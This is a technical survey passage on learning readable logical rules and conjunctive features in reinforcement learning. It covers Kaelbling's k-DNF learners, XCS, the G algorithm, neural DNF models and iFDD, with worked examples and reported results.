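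The agent can use its inputs by keeping a separate set of counts for each combination of them. This takes 1,024 sets for 10 inputs, and each further input doubles the number. The agent also cannot generalise, because what it learns in one state does not affect what it does in a similar one.

### Two learners for k-DNF

Kaelbling's solution is to give up on arbitrary policies and learn only those that a k-DNF can express. Both of her algorithms start from the same list of terms as Valiant's learner, but they replace deletion with methods that tolerate noise. The list includes only terms with exactly k literals, since a shorter term such as L can be written as (L AND F) OR (L AND NOT F). There are

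$$2^k\binom{M}{k}$$

of them, which is 24 for the toy agent with k = 2 and 180 for 10 inputs.

The first algorithm, LARCKDNF, feeds the terms to a linear associator, a simple learner that gives each of its inputs a weight. Here an input t<sub>j</sub> is 1 if term j is true in the current state and 0 otherwise. One set of weights, v, predicts the reward. Another set, w, chooses the action: the agent takes action 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs, plus some random noise for exploration, is above zero. After each step, with action a and reward r, the weights change as follows:

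$$p = \sum_j v_j t_j, \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha (r-p)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)t_j, \qquad v_j \leftarrow v_j + \beta (r-p)\,t_j$$

The constants α and β set the speed of learning. If the reward is higher than the prediction p, the action becomes more likely when the same terms are true again, and if lower, less likely. The comparison with p matters when even the better action usually fails. If one action succeeds 20% of the time and the other 10%, a learner that simply weakens an action after each failure would weaken both.

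This algorithm learns a weighted sum over all the terms, which is hard to read. The second algorithm, IEKDNF, produces a formula. For each term, it keeps four counts: how often the agent tried each action while the term was true (n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub>), and how often each of them brought a reward (s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub>). A term belongs to the condition for action 1 if it passes two tests. Action 1 must have the higher upper bound, and the difference between the two success rates must be statistically significant:

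$$\left|\frac{\dfrac{s_1}{n_1}-\dfrac{s_0}{n_0}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_0}+\dfrac{1}{n_1}\right)}}\right| \ge z', \qquad \hat p = \frac{s_0+s_1}{n_0+n_1}$$

The agent takes action 1 if any term in the condition is true in the current state, and action 0 otherwise.

For example, let action 1 be "turn left" and action 0 be "go forward". When L AND F was true, turning left was rewarded 18 times out of 20 and going forward twice out of 20. The statistic is 5.1, so the term enters the condition. When L AND NOT F was true, turning left was rewarded twice out of 20 and going forward once out of 20. Turning left has the higher bound, but the statistic is only 0.6, so the term stays out. Without the second test, irrelevant terms would keep entering and leaving the condition by chance. This would cause many mistakes, because one true term is enough to trigger action 1.

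A reader can print the current formula at any point in training. Both algorithms use memory and time per step proportional to the number of terms, which is of order M<sup>k</sup>. A linear associator over the raw inputs needs only order M, and a neural network with H hidden units needs order MH.

### Results on three test problems

Kaelbling compared five learners on three artificial tasks. In each, the inputs were random and independent from step to step, so the agent's actions did not affect which states it saw. The tasks tested how well the learners coped with noise and with feedback on one action at a time, but not how well they coped with a shifting distribution of states. The last two columns of the table give the chance of a reward for action 1 and for action 0.

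| Task | Inputs | Condition for action 1 | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (x<sub>0</sub> AND x<sub>1</sub>) OR (x<sub>1</sub> AND x<sub>2</sub>) | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | (x<sub>0</sub> AND NOT x<sub>1</sub>) OR (x<sub>1</sub> AND NOT x<sub>2</sub>) OR (x<sub>2</sub> AND NOT x<sub>0</sub>) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | x<sub>2</sub> AND NOT x<sub>5</sub> | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 |

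The next table gives the average reward per step over 100 runs of 3,000 steps, with k = 2 and settings tuned for each learner on each task. The row for the best fixed action shows the average reward an agent would get by always taking that action, calculated from the task probabilities.

| Learner | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval estimation, one table entry per input combination | 0.583 | 0.897 | 0.721 |
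| Linear associator on raw inputs | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Neural network (backpropagation) | 0.546 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Linear associator on k-DNF terms | 0.578 | 0.890 | 0.747 |
| Interval estimation on k-DNF terms | 0.579 | 0.890 | 0.794 |
| Random actions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Best fixed action | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Optimal policy | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.825 |

On the two small tasks, the table-based learner was slightly but significantly better than the rest, and the two k-DNF learners came close. The linear associator on raw inputs could not have solved task 2, because the condition is true unless all three inputs are equal, and no weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold can express that. The neural network was hard to tune, and Kaelbling notes that it was still improving at the end of the runs, so it might have caught up with more time.

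The order reversed in Task 3. With 1,024 input combinations, the table-based learner saw each one only about three times, and it did slightly worse than an agent that always takes action 0. The k-DNF learner with counts did best, scoring about three quarters of the way from random to optimal. The linear associator did worse on terms than on the 10 raw inputs. With terms, it had 180 weights to learn, and Kaelbling had to lower one of its learning rates to keep them from growing without limit.

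Kaelbling reports that the k-DNF learner with counts found the right condition early in task 3 and then got slightly worse, because chance fluctuations let extra terms in. The task's probabilities suggest another cause. Consider the term x<sub>2</sub> AND x<sub>3</sub>, where x<sub>3</sub> is irrelevant. When this term is true, an agent that already acts correctly takes action 1 if x<sub>5</sub> is false, with a success rate of 0.9, and action 0 if x<sub>5</sub> is true, with a success rate of 0.8. The counts therefore favour action 1. Over 3,000 steps, the test statistic would reach about 3.8, above the threshold of 3.5 that Kaelbling used for this task, and the term would enter the condition. More data would not prevent this, because the agent's own policy causes the counts to compare the two actions in different states.

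Kaelbling's companion paper from the same year, subtitled *A Generate and Test Algorithm*, limits the size of the whole formula, such as its depth or number of symbols, instead of the length of each term. This limit is closer to what readers need, and the algorithm can consider nested formulas such as F AND (L OR W), which is shorter than its DNF. It searches through formulas while the agent acts and uses the rewards to judge them. Kaelbling reports very good performance compared with existing methods.

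### Several actions and delayed reward

Kaelbling's algorithms produce a single Boolean output, so they can choose between only two actions. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes this as a serious limit that makes the methods difficult to apply (section *Logic-Based Methods*). Even the toy agent needs two output bits, because it has three actions.

A separate learner can be trained for each bit, but all of them get the same reward. If there are five bits and each learner is right 90% of the time, then when one learner chooses the right bit, at least one of the other four is wrong 34% of the time, which makes the joint action wrong. In the survey's terms, this makes the reward very unreliable. CASCADE trains the learners together to produce a joint output, which is considerably more reliable but can take more computation.

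When reward is delayed, most of the toy agent's steps bring none, so the four counts for each term would stay almost empty. The agent can learn a value function alongside the condition and treat r + γV(s′) as its immediate reward. Here r is the reward for the current step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. This is the temporal difference method. Kaelbling and colleagues note that people have used learners of this type inside architectures built on it.

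V changes as the agent learns, so the same action in the same state later gets a different reward. The linear associator can adjust to this. For the statistical learners, Kaelbling suggests letting old counts decay. If the agent has not tried an action for a long time, the action's confidence interval slowly widens until the agent tries it again. She implemented and tested these extensions but gives no figures for them.

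### Learning classifier systems

Learning classifier systems handle several actions and delayed reward from the start. They keep a population of rules, each with a condition and an action, and use an evolutionary search to find better ones. The best-known system is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995 in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*.

A condition in XCS is a string with one symbol per input: 1 for true, 0 for false and # for "don't care". If the toy agent's inputs are in the order L, W, F, K, then 1#1# is the conjunction L AND F. Two rules for turning left, with the conditions 1#1# and #11#, together express the correct 2-DNF.

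Each rule also has a prediction p of the reward its action will bring, an estimate e of how far off that prediction usually is, and a fitness. At each step, XCS collects the rules whose conditions match the current state. For every action, it averages the predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving more weight to fitter rules. It then usually takes the action with the highest average, and sometimes explores. After the reward r arrives, the rules that recommended the action change as follows:

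$$P = r + \gamma \max_a \bar p(s',a), \qquad e \leftarrow e + \beta(|P-p|-e), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta(P-p)$$

Here p̄(s′, a) is the average prediction for action a in the next state, so predictions of later rewards spread back to earlier steps.

A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts reward, not on how much reward it predicts. Suppose that turning left gives a reward of 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise, and that clear cells, lava and walls are equally common. The rule with condition ##1#, which requires only F, predicts 0.67 and has an average error of 0.44, because turning left is wrong whenever the cell ahead is clear. The rule with condition 1#1# predicts 1 and has no error. XCS therefore favours the second rule, even though the first also has a fairly high average reward.

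XCS occasionally copies fit rules from among those that match the current state, mixes their conditions, and makes small random changes. The condition 1#11, which also requires the key, is just as accurate as 1#1# but matches half as often, so it has fewer chances to be copied. Over time, this favours conditions that are as general as possible without losing accuracy.

Noise makes accuracy harder to judge. If the right action is rewarded only 60% of the time, as in Kaelbling's first task, even a perfect condition has an average error of 0.48, which is higher than the 0.44 of the overly general rule in the example without noise. Readability also suffers, because a population typically contains hundreds of overlapping rules, including some kept because they accurately predict a low reward. Someone who wants a short condition for "turn left" still has to select and simplify the rules that matter.

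### The G algorithm

Another approach lets the agent work out which inputs matter. *Generalization over Input*, a section of the 1996 survey, uses the term "structural credit assignment" for the problem of deciding how the different parts of an input affect the right output. *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) introduced the G algorithm, which solves this problem by growing a decision tree.

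G starts with a single leaf, so it treats all states as the same. It estimates the total future reward for each action and keeps separate statistics for when each input bit is 0 and when it is 1. If a statistical test shows that a bit makes a difference, G splits the leaf on that bit and repeats the process in the two new leaves. Because G compares estimates of future reward, it can find bits that affect only later rewards.

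With the rewards from the XCS example, the action "turn left" has an average reward of 0.67 when F is true and 0 when F is false, so F shows the clearest difference. After G splits on F, the average reward in the leaf with a free left cell differs with L, and a further split separates the wall from the clear cell. The average is 0.33 with or without the key, so G has no basis for splitting on K. The paths to the leaves where turning left has the highest value form a DNF.

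G can miss bits that matter only in combination. In Kaelbling's second task, action 1 is right in three quarters of the states where x<sub>0</sub> is true and in three quarters of those where it is false, and the same holds for the other two bits. No bit makes a difference by itself, so G would make its first split only through a chance result of its test. The k-DNF learners came close to the optimum on this task because they test pairs of literals from the beginning.

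Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. In one domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, but backpropagation never did, even though they tried many combinations of settings. They also found that backpropagation had succeeded on an earlier problem because the problem was linear, so a much simpler learner could have solved it too.

### Soft AND and OR units

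Most reinforcement learning now relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect performance. A formula can't be changed by a small amount, because a literal is either in it or not. Neural DNF models avoid this problem by using units with adjustable weights that behave roughly like AND and OR.

Earlier methods for training agents' rules with gradients often needed human help. One builds its candidate rules from hand-written templates. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another finds near-optimal policies but also produces false rules, so an expert must choose among its rules. *Neural DNF-MT*, by Kexin Gu Baugh, Luke Dickens and Alessandra Russo, needs no templates.

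Its inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and values in between stand for uncertain beliefs. A unit with weights w<sub>i</sub> computes

$$y = \tanh\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \delta\left(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With δ = 1 the unit acts like AND, and with δ = −1 like OR. For L AND F, let both weights be 6, so that β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and y is almost 1. If only one is true, the sum is −6 and y is almost −1. With δ = −1, β becomes +6, and one true input is enough to bring y close to 1. A negative weight stands for a negated literal.

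The size of δ starts at 0.1 and rises to 1 during training, because the model may fail to learn any rules if the units are strict from the start. The AND units feed into OR units, one for each action, and a final step turns the OR units' outputs into action probabilities that add up to 1.

Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes the policy in small steps. A second, ordinary network called the critic estimates the value of each state, and an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than this estimate. Kaelbling's linear associator used its reward prediction in a similar way, but the critic's estimate also includes later rewards.

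Extra penalties prepare the model for conversion into rules. One is the average of |w| · |6 − |w|| over the OR units' weights, which is zero only if every weight is 0, 6 or −6. Others push the AND units' outputs towards −1 or 1 and encourage exactly one OR unit to be true when the policy always takes the same action in a state.

### Turning the weights into rules

After training, the conversion first removes every connection the policy doesn't need. It then picks a threshold τ, sets weights smaller than τ to 0, and sets the rest to 6 or −6. After another round of removal, each AND unit can be read as a conjunction. If the policy acts partly at random, the conversion applies the threshold only to the AND layer, and the OR layer keeps its weights to supply the probabilities in the rules. The proof that the network and the rules agree applies only after the threshold step, so it does not cover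 any performance lost in that step, which can reduce performance.

The paper includes tests on four sets of tasks. In the corridor tasks, the agent must reach a goal, but left and right are swapped in some cells. If the agent can see which cell it is in, it reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps by following the converted rules. If it sees only the walls beside it, it can't tell which cells swap left and right, so it has to act partly at random. The table gives average returns for partly random policies of this kind. Higher returns are better, and each corridor step lowers the return by 1.

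| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 4 cells, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Corridor of 5 cells, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Corridor of 11 cells, only walls visible | −17.63 | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |

In Blackjack, conversion reduced the share of games won from 42.2% to 40.8%. The converted policy had a more serious problem in Taxi, which the average does not show. In two of ten evaluations, it got stuck in some episodes and did not deliver the passenger within 200 steps. Baugh and her co-authors also failed to train the neural DNF model on Taxi with PPO, so they first trained an ordinary network and then taught the model to imitate it.

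The fourth task, Door Corridor, is closest to the toy agent. The agent sees a three-by-three block of cells and has to open three doors on the way to the goal. An extra network layer turns the view into yes/no predicates during training. In 6 of 32 training runs, the agent never learned to finish. All but one of the other 26 could be converted into rules, which reached the goal in the fewest possible steps.

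These rules are short, but they are not always good explanations. In one example, the agent goes forward if a learned predicate is true, and that predicate could be defined as "there is a wall in the top right corner of the view". This works because the corridor never changes, but it would make little sense as a reason to go forward anywhere else.

However, people can edit the rules. In two variants of the task, the agent has to use its door-opening action on the goal instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. After Baugh and her co-authors changed a few rules by hand and converted them back into a network, the agent solved both variants in the fewest possible steps without further training.

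### Why conversion loses performance

A threshold ignores differences between the weights it keeps. Suppose an AND unit for the toy agent has learned the weights 6 for F, 2 for L and 2 for W. If V is the sum of |w<sub>i</sub>| over the literals that are false, then the weighted sum inside tanh is

$$\max_i |w_i| - 2V$$

so the unit is true exactly when V is less than half the largest weight, here 3. F must be true, and at most one of L and W may be false. This is (L AND F) OR (W AND F), the correct condition for "turn left", in a single unit. With a low threshold, the unit becomes F AND L AND W, which is never true on the toy grid. With a higher threshold it becomes F, and the agent turns left even when the cell ahead is clear. No threshold gives the right rule.

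In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) call units like this "entangled". They split such a unit into several conjunctions that together behave the same way as the original. To do this, they look for sets of literals that can all be false without making the unit false, and leave each of the largest such sets out of one conjunction. For the toy unit, these sets are {L} and {W}, which gives the conjunctions (W AND F) and (L AND F).

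They tested this on ten classification datasets and measured the loss from conversion with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed positives and false alarms. The loss was smaller on nine of the ten. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, it fell from 0.316 to 0.029. It rose only on Covertype, from 0.036 to 0.043, where an extra network layer supplies the predicates. The time needed to split a unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs it uses, so the method depends on removing unnecessary connections first.

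None of these tests involved an agent that learns from reward, and the method would not repair the one Door Corridor run that failed to convert, because it splits only AND units and the problem was in an OR unit. The unit for opening a door had three conjunctions as inputs, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the conjunction with weight 0.76 was true, and the unit correctly stayed false. The threshold made all three weights equal, so this conjunction alone could make the unit true, and the rules selected turning right and opening a door at the same time. Baugh and colleagues split only AND units because the method requires inputs of exactly −1 or 1, and OR units often receive values in between. When they tried splitting OR units too, the results were worse than with a plain threshold.

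Two papers address related problems. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a model pre-trained on synthetic data that can produce rules for a new dataset without further training. The model learns from labels, not from reward, and the paper uses a neural DNF trained from scratch as a baseline. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a designer supplies incomplete rules before training, such as "pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door", along with a level of confidence in them. The agent favours the actions these rules suggest when it explores. Its final policy is still a neural network, so the rules can speed up learning but do not describe what the agent has learned.

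## Adding conjunctions as features of a value function

A condition can also be one of the weighted features in an agent's value function. If the features are single predicates, the agent learns quickly but can't express some values. Adding conjunctions solves this, and the agent can use its prediction errors to find the ones it needs.

### What a sum of single predicates cannot express

In a weighted sum, a predicate adds the same amount wherever it is true. The toy agent's key, for example, would add as much value to a state far from any door as to a state in front of one.

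The smallest case has two predicates, A and B. The value is 1 when both hold and 0 when only one does. An exact fit would need weights of 0 for A and 0 for B that add up to 1, which is impossible. If the three situations are equally common, the best compromise minimises the squared error

$$w_A^2 + w_B^2 + (1 - w_A - w_B)^2$$

and gives each predicate a weight of 1/3. The estimate is then wrong by 1/3 in every case:

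| Situation | True value | Estimate | Error | Estimate with A AND B as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 | 1 |

The last column uses weights of 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the conjunction.

A conjunction can also lower a value. Geramifard (2012), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning Using Representation Learning and Safe Exploration*, gives an example with two coordinates, x and y, that are each 0 or 1. The value is 2 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Weights of 2 for "x = 1" and "y = 1" give the right value in three of the four states, but add up to 4 when both coordinates are 1. Adding the conjunction "x = 1 and y = 1" with a weight of −4 brings that value down to 0.

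A set of n predicates has about 2<sup>n</sup> possible conjunctions, which is too many to add from the start when n is large. Geramifard considers five drones, each with 10 fuel levels and 100 possible locations. A separate weight for each of the 10<sup>15</sup> states would take up 2 petabytes. Like Kaelbling's separate counts for each combination of inputs, these weights would not generalise. So it makes sense to start with single predicates, whose weights apply in many states, and add conjunctions where errors persist.

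### How iFDD chooses conjunctions

Geramifard, Doshi and colleagues (2011), in *Online Discovery of Feature Dependencies*, introduced an algorithm that does this, called incremental feature dependency discovery (iFDD). It works with any method that learns a value function step by step from yes/no features. After each step, the agent computes the temporal difference error

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

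Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and a′ is the next action. The error is positive if things turned out better than the agent predicted. The agent then does the following:

1. It adjusts the weights of all active features, meaning those that are true in the current state and count towards the estimate.
2. It lists all pairs of active features. The conjunction of each pair is a candidate unless it is already a feature.
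3. It adds the size of the error, |δ|, to a running total for each candidate, called the candidate's relevance.
4. If a candidate's relevance exceeds a threshold ξ, the candidate becomes a feature for every action. Its first weight is the sum of the two weights it combines.
5. From then on, whenever the new conjunction is true, the agent switches off the features it contains.

The last step creates what Geramifard and colleagues call a sparse summary. The agent goes through its features from the longest conjunction to the shortest and activates those that are true, until they cover every true predicate. If A, B and C hold and (A AND B) is a feature, the active features are (A AND B) and C. The agent combines these into the next candidate, (A AND B AND C), and so builds longer conjunctions from shorter ones.

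In the two-predicate example, suppose that the weights have settled at 1/3, that they hardly move from one visit to the next, and that each episode ends after one step, so the error is the reward minus the estimate. With a threshold of 1, the relevance of A AND B develops like this:

| Visit with both A and B | Size of error | Relevance | Added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/3 | No |
| Second | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |
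| Third | 1/3 | 1 | No, since it must exceed 1 |
| Fourth | 1/3 | 4/3 | Yes |

Visits with only A or only B don't count, because the pair isn't active. The new feature starts with a weight of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so the estimate doesn't jump. This weight can then move to 1 without affecting the other two. If each update corrects half of the error, it goes to 5/6, then 11/12, and so on. The weight of A now matters only when B is false, and vice versa, so both weights can fall from 1/3 towards 0.

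The amount of computation per step depends on how many predicates are true at once, not on the total number of features. With k active features, tracking the pairs takes on the order of k² operations. Finding the sparse summary takes more, up to the order of k2<sup>k</sup>, which is about 49,000 for k = 12.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem in the 2011 paper applies to a fixed policy under which the agent keeps returning to every state. Under such a policy, iFDD with temporal difference learning will, with probability one, either reach zero error everywhere or discover all possible conjunctions of the initial features. In the second case, each state has one active feature, the conjunction of everything true in it. The value function is then a lookup table with an entry for each combination of predicates, and no other function of the same predicates could distinguish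 more states. If some states satisfy exactly the same predicates, the remaining error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error.

This guarantee doesn't limit how many features iFDD creates or how long it takes. With d variables that each take one of q values, iFDD may create up to (q + 1)<sup>d</sup> − 1 features, which is more than the q<sup>d</sup> entries of a plain table. The paper also includes a version of the guarantee for a policy that changes during training, but that version covers the discovery of features, not whether the agent ends up with the best policy.

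Adding conjunctions also can't make up for a missing predicate, despite the theorem. If no initial feature records a drone's location, no conjunction of the others can recover it. Likewise, no conjunction can distinguish the toy agent's two squares with the same L, W, F and K. A state in which no predicate is true has no active feature, so its estimate stays at 0. Geramifard's thesis handles this case with an extra feature that is true when all others are false.

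For numerical inputs, the thesis partly addresses this with an extension called ARiFDD, which splits an initial feature such as "fuel between 0 and 10" in two when errors persist and there are no more conjunctions to add. On a pendulum-balancing task, ARiFDD's final performance was at least as good as plain iFDD's for every initial division of the inputs that Geramifard tried. ARiFDD can improve a poorly chosen cutoff, but the designer still has to decide which quantities the agent measures.

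### Results on four tasks

Geramifard and colleagues combined iFDD with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that updates its value estimates after every step, and trained agents for 100,000 steps. In the first task, the agent balances a pendulum for up to 3,000 steps. In BlocksWorld, it stacks six blocks in a given order, and 30% of its moves fail. In the surveillance task, it controls three drones that have limited fuel and must watch two targets. In the rescue task, a medic drone and a communication drone save injured people. The feature counts in the table are averages, with each feature counted once for every action.

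| Task | State-action pairs | Initial features | Features after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,200 | 120 | 546 |
| BlocksWorld | 368,316 | 1,296 | 9,882 |
| Surveillance | about 150 million | 1,377 | 17,670 |
| Rescue | over 200 million | 5,632 | 10,022 |

One baseline used only the initial features, and another used a full table. The other two, adaptive tile coding and sparse distributed memories, also refine their features during training. Each of their features covers a limited range of every input variable, so it applies to few states when there are many variables. A conjunction of fuel and location can apply to more states because it doesn't depend on the other variables.

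The advantage of iFDD grew with the size of the task. On the pendulum, sparse distributed memories did better at the first test after 10,000 steps, and both methods found good policies quickly. In BlocksWorld, the table needed three times as much data as iFDD to perform equally well. In the surveillance task, the agent with the table still kept all its drones in the maintenance area after 100,000 steps, while the iFDD agent began sending them out after 20,000. Geramifard reports that iFDD's final performance was more than 12 times that of the next best method, the initial features alone. The agent using only those features misjudged what happens when a drone runs out of fuel, because the penalty applies only outside the refuelling area. In the rescue task, the initial features did well for the first 10,000 steps, but iFDD outperformed all other methods after 20,000.

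These gains could have come from having more features of any kind, so Geramifard and colleagues also compared iFDD with an agent that added the same number of conjunctions at random. iFDD was significantly better on all four tasks. In BlocksWorld, the average final return was −0.24 with iFDD and −0.80 with random conjunctions. In the surveillance task, it was 280 with iFDD and 174 with random conjunctions. The errors therefore help to find useful conjunctions. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement because a good value depends on the task, but iFDD beat the initial features and the table for most of the values they tried.

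### Why randomness keeps adding features

iFDD adds up the sizes of errors and ignores their signs, so it can't distinguish a wrong estimate from bad luck. Suppose that when C and D both hold, the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If each predicate has a weight of 1/4, the estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, and yet every visit produces an error of +0.5 or −0.5. With a threshold of 1, iFDD adds C AND D on the third visit, sooner than it added the useful conjunction A AND B.

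In a random environment, the error is never zero everywhere, so the convergence theorem implies that iFDD eventually adds every conjunction. Unnecessary conjunctions don't make the estimate wrong, but they take computing time and slow learning, because the agent now has to learn about C AND D separately from C and D.

Geramifard, Walsh and colleagues (2013), in *Batch-iFDD for Representation Expansion in Large MDPs*, changed both the procedure and the measure. Batch-iFDD collects a sample of experience under a fixed policy, calculates the best weights for the current features, adds the one candidate with the highest relevance, and repeats. It needs no threshold. The version called Batch-iFDD+ also adds up the errors with their signs and divides by the square root of the number of visits:

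$$\text{iFDD: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \text{iFDD+: } \frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\right|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The sums run over the n visits in which the candidate is true. The new measure equals the size of the average error times √n. It resembles the test statistic in Kaelbling's k-DNF learner but isn't divided by the standard deviation. For A AND B, the error is always +1/3, so the measure is √n/3 and grows with each visit. For C AND D, the errors mostly cancel, and the signed measure has a standard deviation of 0.5 however large n gets. With a threshold of 2, A AND B would qualify on the 37th visit, while C AND D would have to deviate by four standard deviations.

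The division also favours narrow candidates. If two conjunctions both have a summed error of 20, but one was true 100 times and the other 25 times, their scores are 2 and 4. The narrower one covers the same error with fewer states, so giving it a weight does less harm to the value estimates of other states.

This measure comes from a proof that, under certain conditions, the candidate with the highest score has the largest guaranteed reduction in the error bound. One condition is that the cosine of the angle between the feature and the error, both treated as lists with one number per state, exceeds the discount factor γ. For A AND B the cosine is 0.58, and γ is usually above 0.9, so the guarantee does not cover this example, although the conjunction removes the error completely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments are better evidence for the measure than the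 proof.

Those experiments compared Batch-iFDD+ with OMP-TD, which also adds the feature that best matches the remaining error but chooses it from a pool prepared in advance. The largest task was a network of 20 computers, each up or down, with about a million states. OMP-TD with a pool of 2,000 features had the lower error for the first eight rounds because it could pick conjunctions of three predicates immediately. After ten rounds, Batch-iFDD+ had a lower error than every version of OMP-TD, and it reached the final accuracy of the 2,000-feature version in less than a quarter of the time. It found conjunctions of eight predicates, and 20 computers have about 32 million conjunctions of that length, far too many for a prepared pool. These tests measured the accuracy of value estimates for a fixed policy and didn't involve an agent that improves its behaviour.

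Geramifard's thesis also tests the new measure on learning agents. In the surveillance task, iFDD+ performed significantly better than iFDD with less than half as many features. The two performed about the same in the rescue task and BlocksWorld, but iFDD+ used fewer features in the rescue task and roughly twice as many in BlocksWorld.

Like the G algorithm, the signed measure can miss predicates that matter only in combination. Suppose a state is worth 1 if an odd number of three predicates hold and 0 otherwise, with all combinations equally common. With a feature for each predicate and its negation, the best weighted sum is 0.5 everywhere. For every pair, half of the errors are +0.5 and half are −0.5, so only chance can make a pair look relevant. But the algorithm has to add a pair before it can consider all three predicates together. The original iFDD would add the pairs and then the conjunctions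 of all three. Geramifard left a convergence proof for the online version of iFDD+ to future work. The thesis's pseudocode for that version has no absolute value around the sum, so it would never add a pair whose outcomes are always worse than predicted. The 2013 formula fixes this.

### Conjunctions in game programs

Game programmers used weighted conjunctions before iFDD. Buro's *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* describes GLEM, a method for judging Othello positions. The programmer supplies simple tests, such as what a particular square contains. The program extends conjunctions one test at a time and keeps those that match at least a minimum number of training positions, to avoid fitting chance patterns. Buro fitted more than a million weights to eleven million scored positions. When GLEM evaluates a position, it uses only the most specific conjunctions that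 match, much as iFDD's sparse summary does.

According to Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, the Othello program Logistello, in which he pioneered this approach, beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. For chess, Buro recommends adding tests such as "piece A attacks piece B" by hand, because expressing them through the contents of individual squares would take long formulas.

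Sturtevant and White (2007), in *Feature Construction for Reinforcement Learning in Hearts*, used reward to learn the weights. In the card game Hearts, players try to avoid penalty points, and the queen of spades alone is worth 13. Sturtevant and White wrote 60 predicates by hand, generated all their conjunctions up to a given length, and trained a weighted sum to predict whether the player would take the queen. The resulting program lost to an expert-tuned one when it used single predicates or conjunctions of up to two (1,830 features) or three (34,280), but won with conjunctions of up to four (523,685). Programmers have taken a similar approach to Atari games, building features from pairs of screen elements.

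These methods differ in how they limit the number of conjunctions. Buro keeps the common ones, Sturtevant and White keep all of them up to a fixed length, and iFDD keeps those where errors accumulate. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) consider simple linear policies over such patterns unlikely to match the best play of deep neural networks, so Logistello's strength is not typical of what to expect from any of these methods now.

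### Features built from shared attributes

*Concept-Aware Feature Extraction for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Winder and desJardins, builds conjunctions from the attributes of objects. The method looks for groups of objects that share attributes, called "concepts", such as everything red, every chair, or every red chair. Each group becomes a yes/no feature in a weighted sum. In a simple traffic task, the agent should go when the light is green and ignore cars of various colours. After training, the largest weight was on the action "go" combined with "shape is light AND colour is green", and the smallest was on "go" with a red light, both of which a reader can easily check against the task.

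In a harder task, the agent pushes coloured blocks into matching closets. With one block, agents with these features needed about twice as many steps and episodes as ordinary agents to find a good policy. When Winder and desJardins moved to a task with two blocks, the agents with these features adapted faster because they could reuse their weights, while the ordinary agents had to start from scratch. This comparison shows that transfer helps, but not that these features transfer better than others would. Winder and desJardins call their results preliminary.

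### Whether a person can read the sum

Each feature in these systems is easy to read. In Hearts, the most important feature for avoiding the queen of spades is true when the player is about to lead and holds exactly one spade below the queen, and the opponent with the queen has no other spade. Leading that low spade forces the opponent to play the queen, and someone other than the leader takes it. Sturtevant and White note that novices also learn this quickly.

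The sum is much harder to read. Many of the Hearts features are nearly the same. For avoiding the queen, the second, fourth and fifth most important features are the most important one with an irrelevant condition added, such as having no hearts. The largest weight for taking the queen is 0.125, on a scale where the queen counts 13, so predicting with certainty that the player will take her requires at least 104 active features. Some features are also misleading when read alone. The feature for holding the queen with one lower spade when the player to lead has no spades has a weight of −0.040, which suggests safety. But whenever it is active, so is the feature for holding the queen with one lower spade, which has a weight of +0.123. The negative weight therefore only reduces the predicted danger.

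Even the sign of a weight may be meaningless. In the example with two coordinates, suppose the value is 0 when both are 0, 2 when exactly one is 1, and 4 when both are 1. Weights of 0 and 2 for x = 0 and x = 1, and the same for y, express this exactly. So do weights of 5 and 7 for x with −5 and −3 for y. A reader of the second version might conclude that every value of y is bad, although the two versions give identical estimates in every state. For y, only the difference between its two weights is meaningful, and it is 2 in both versions.

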